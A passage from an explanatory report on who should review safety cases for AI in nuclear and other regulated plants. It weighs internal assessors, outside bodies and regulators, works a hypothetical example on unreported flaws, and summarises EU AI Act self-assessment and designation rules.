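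The reviewer could be an internal assessor, an outside company or the regulator. Internal assessors know the plant best, and they can inspect the pipework, talk to the engineer who used the model and look up old calculations. But they work for the same company as the people whose deadline depends on the answer. ONR expects licensees to combine internal independent oversight with outside assessments and peer reviews.

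Outside assessors are less exposed to that pressure, though the company they assess usually pays them. They may also lack time or access. Haddon-Cave found that an independent adviser on the Nimrod had signed off the safety case work without reading the reports.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an internal assessor spots 80% of the flaws in a safety case but yields to pressure not to report a quarter of those, and so reports 60% of all the flaws. An outside assessor reports every flaw they spot but spots only 50%, so they are the less effective check despite being more independent. If the flaws that one fails to report are unrelated to those the other fails to report, using both would leave 20% unreported, compared with 40% for the internal assessor alone.

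EU law lets some providers of "high-risk" AI assess their own systems, including providers of safety components for electricity or gas supply. Manufacturers of regulated products that already have the option of self-assessment may keep it only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until those documents exist, these manufacturers will need an outside body. Outside bodies must show that they are competent to assess the particular type of AI, and the EU has created separate codes for image processing, generative AI and other technologies. Bodies that already assess regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

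Regulators can refuse permission, and they have no sale or project that depends on the answer. But they have few AI specialists, see only part of the evidence and may become attached to an idea they helped develop. ONR has sensibly guarded against such attachment. The staff who explored the weld reader with industry did not commit ONR to accepting it, and an independent regulatory team will make any future decision.

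Regulators also use AI themselves. The NRC says that AI helps it review complex licence applications, and ONR (2026) used AI, with human oversight, in drafting its revised principles. If an applicant writes a safety analysis with one model and the regulator reviews it with a similar one, the regulator may miss the same errors as the applicant.

Assessors therefore need independent methods as well as organisational independence. For AI that could defeat a safety function, a sensible minimum is an internal assessor with the power to stop the project, plus an outside specialist where the site lacks AI expertise. The regulator can then examine a sample in depth, starting from the original data for at least part of it.
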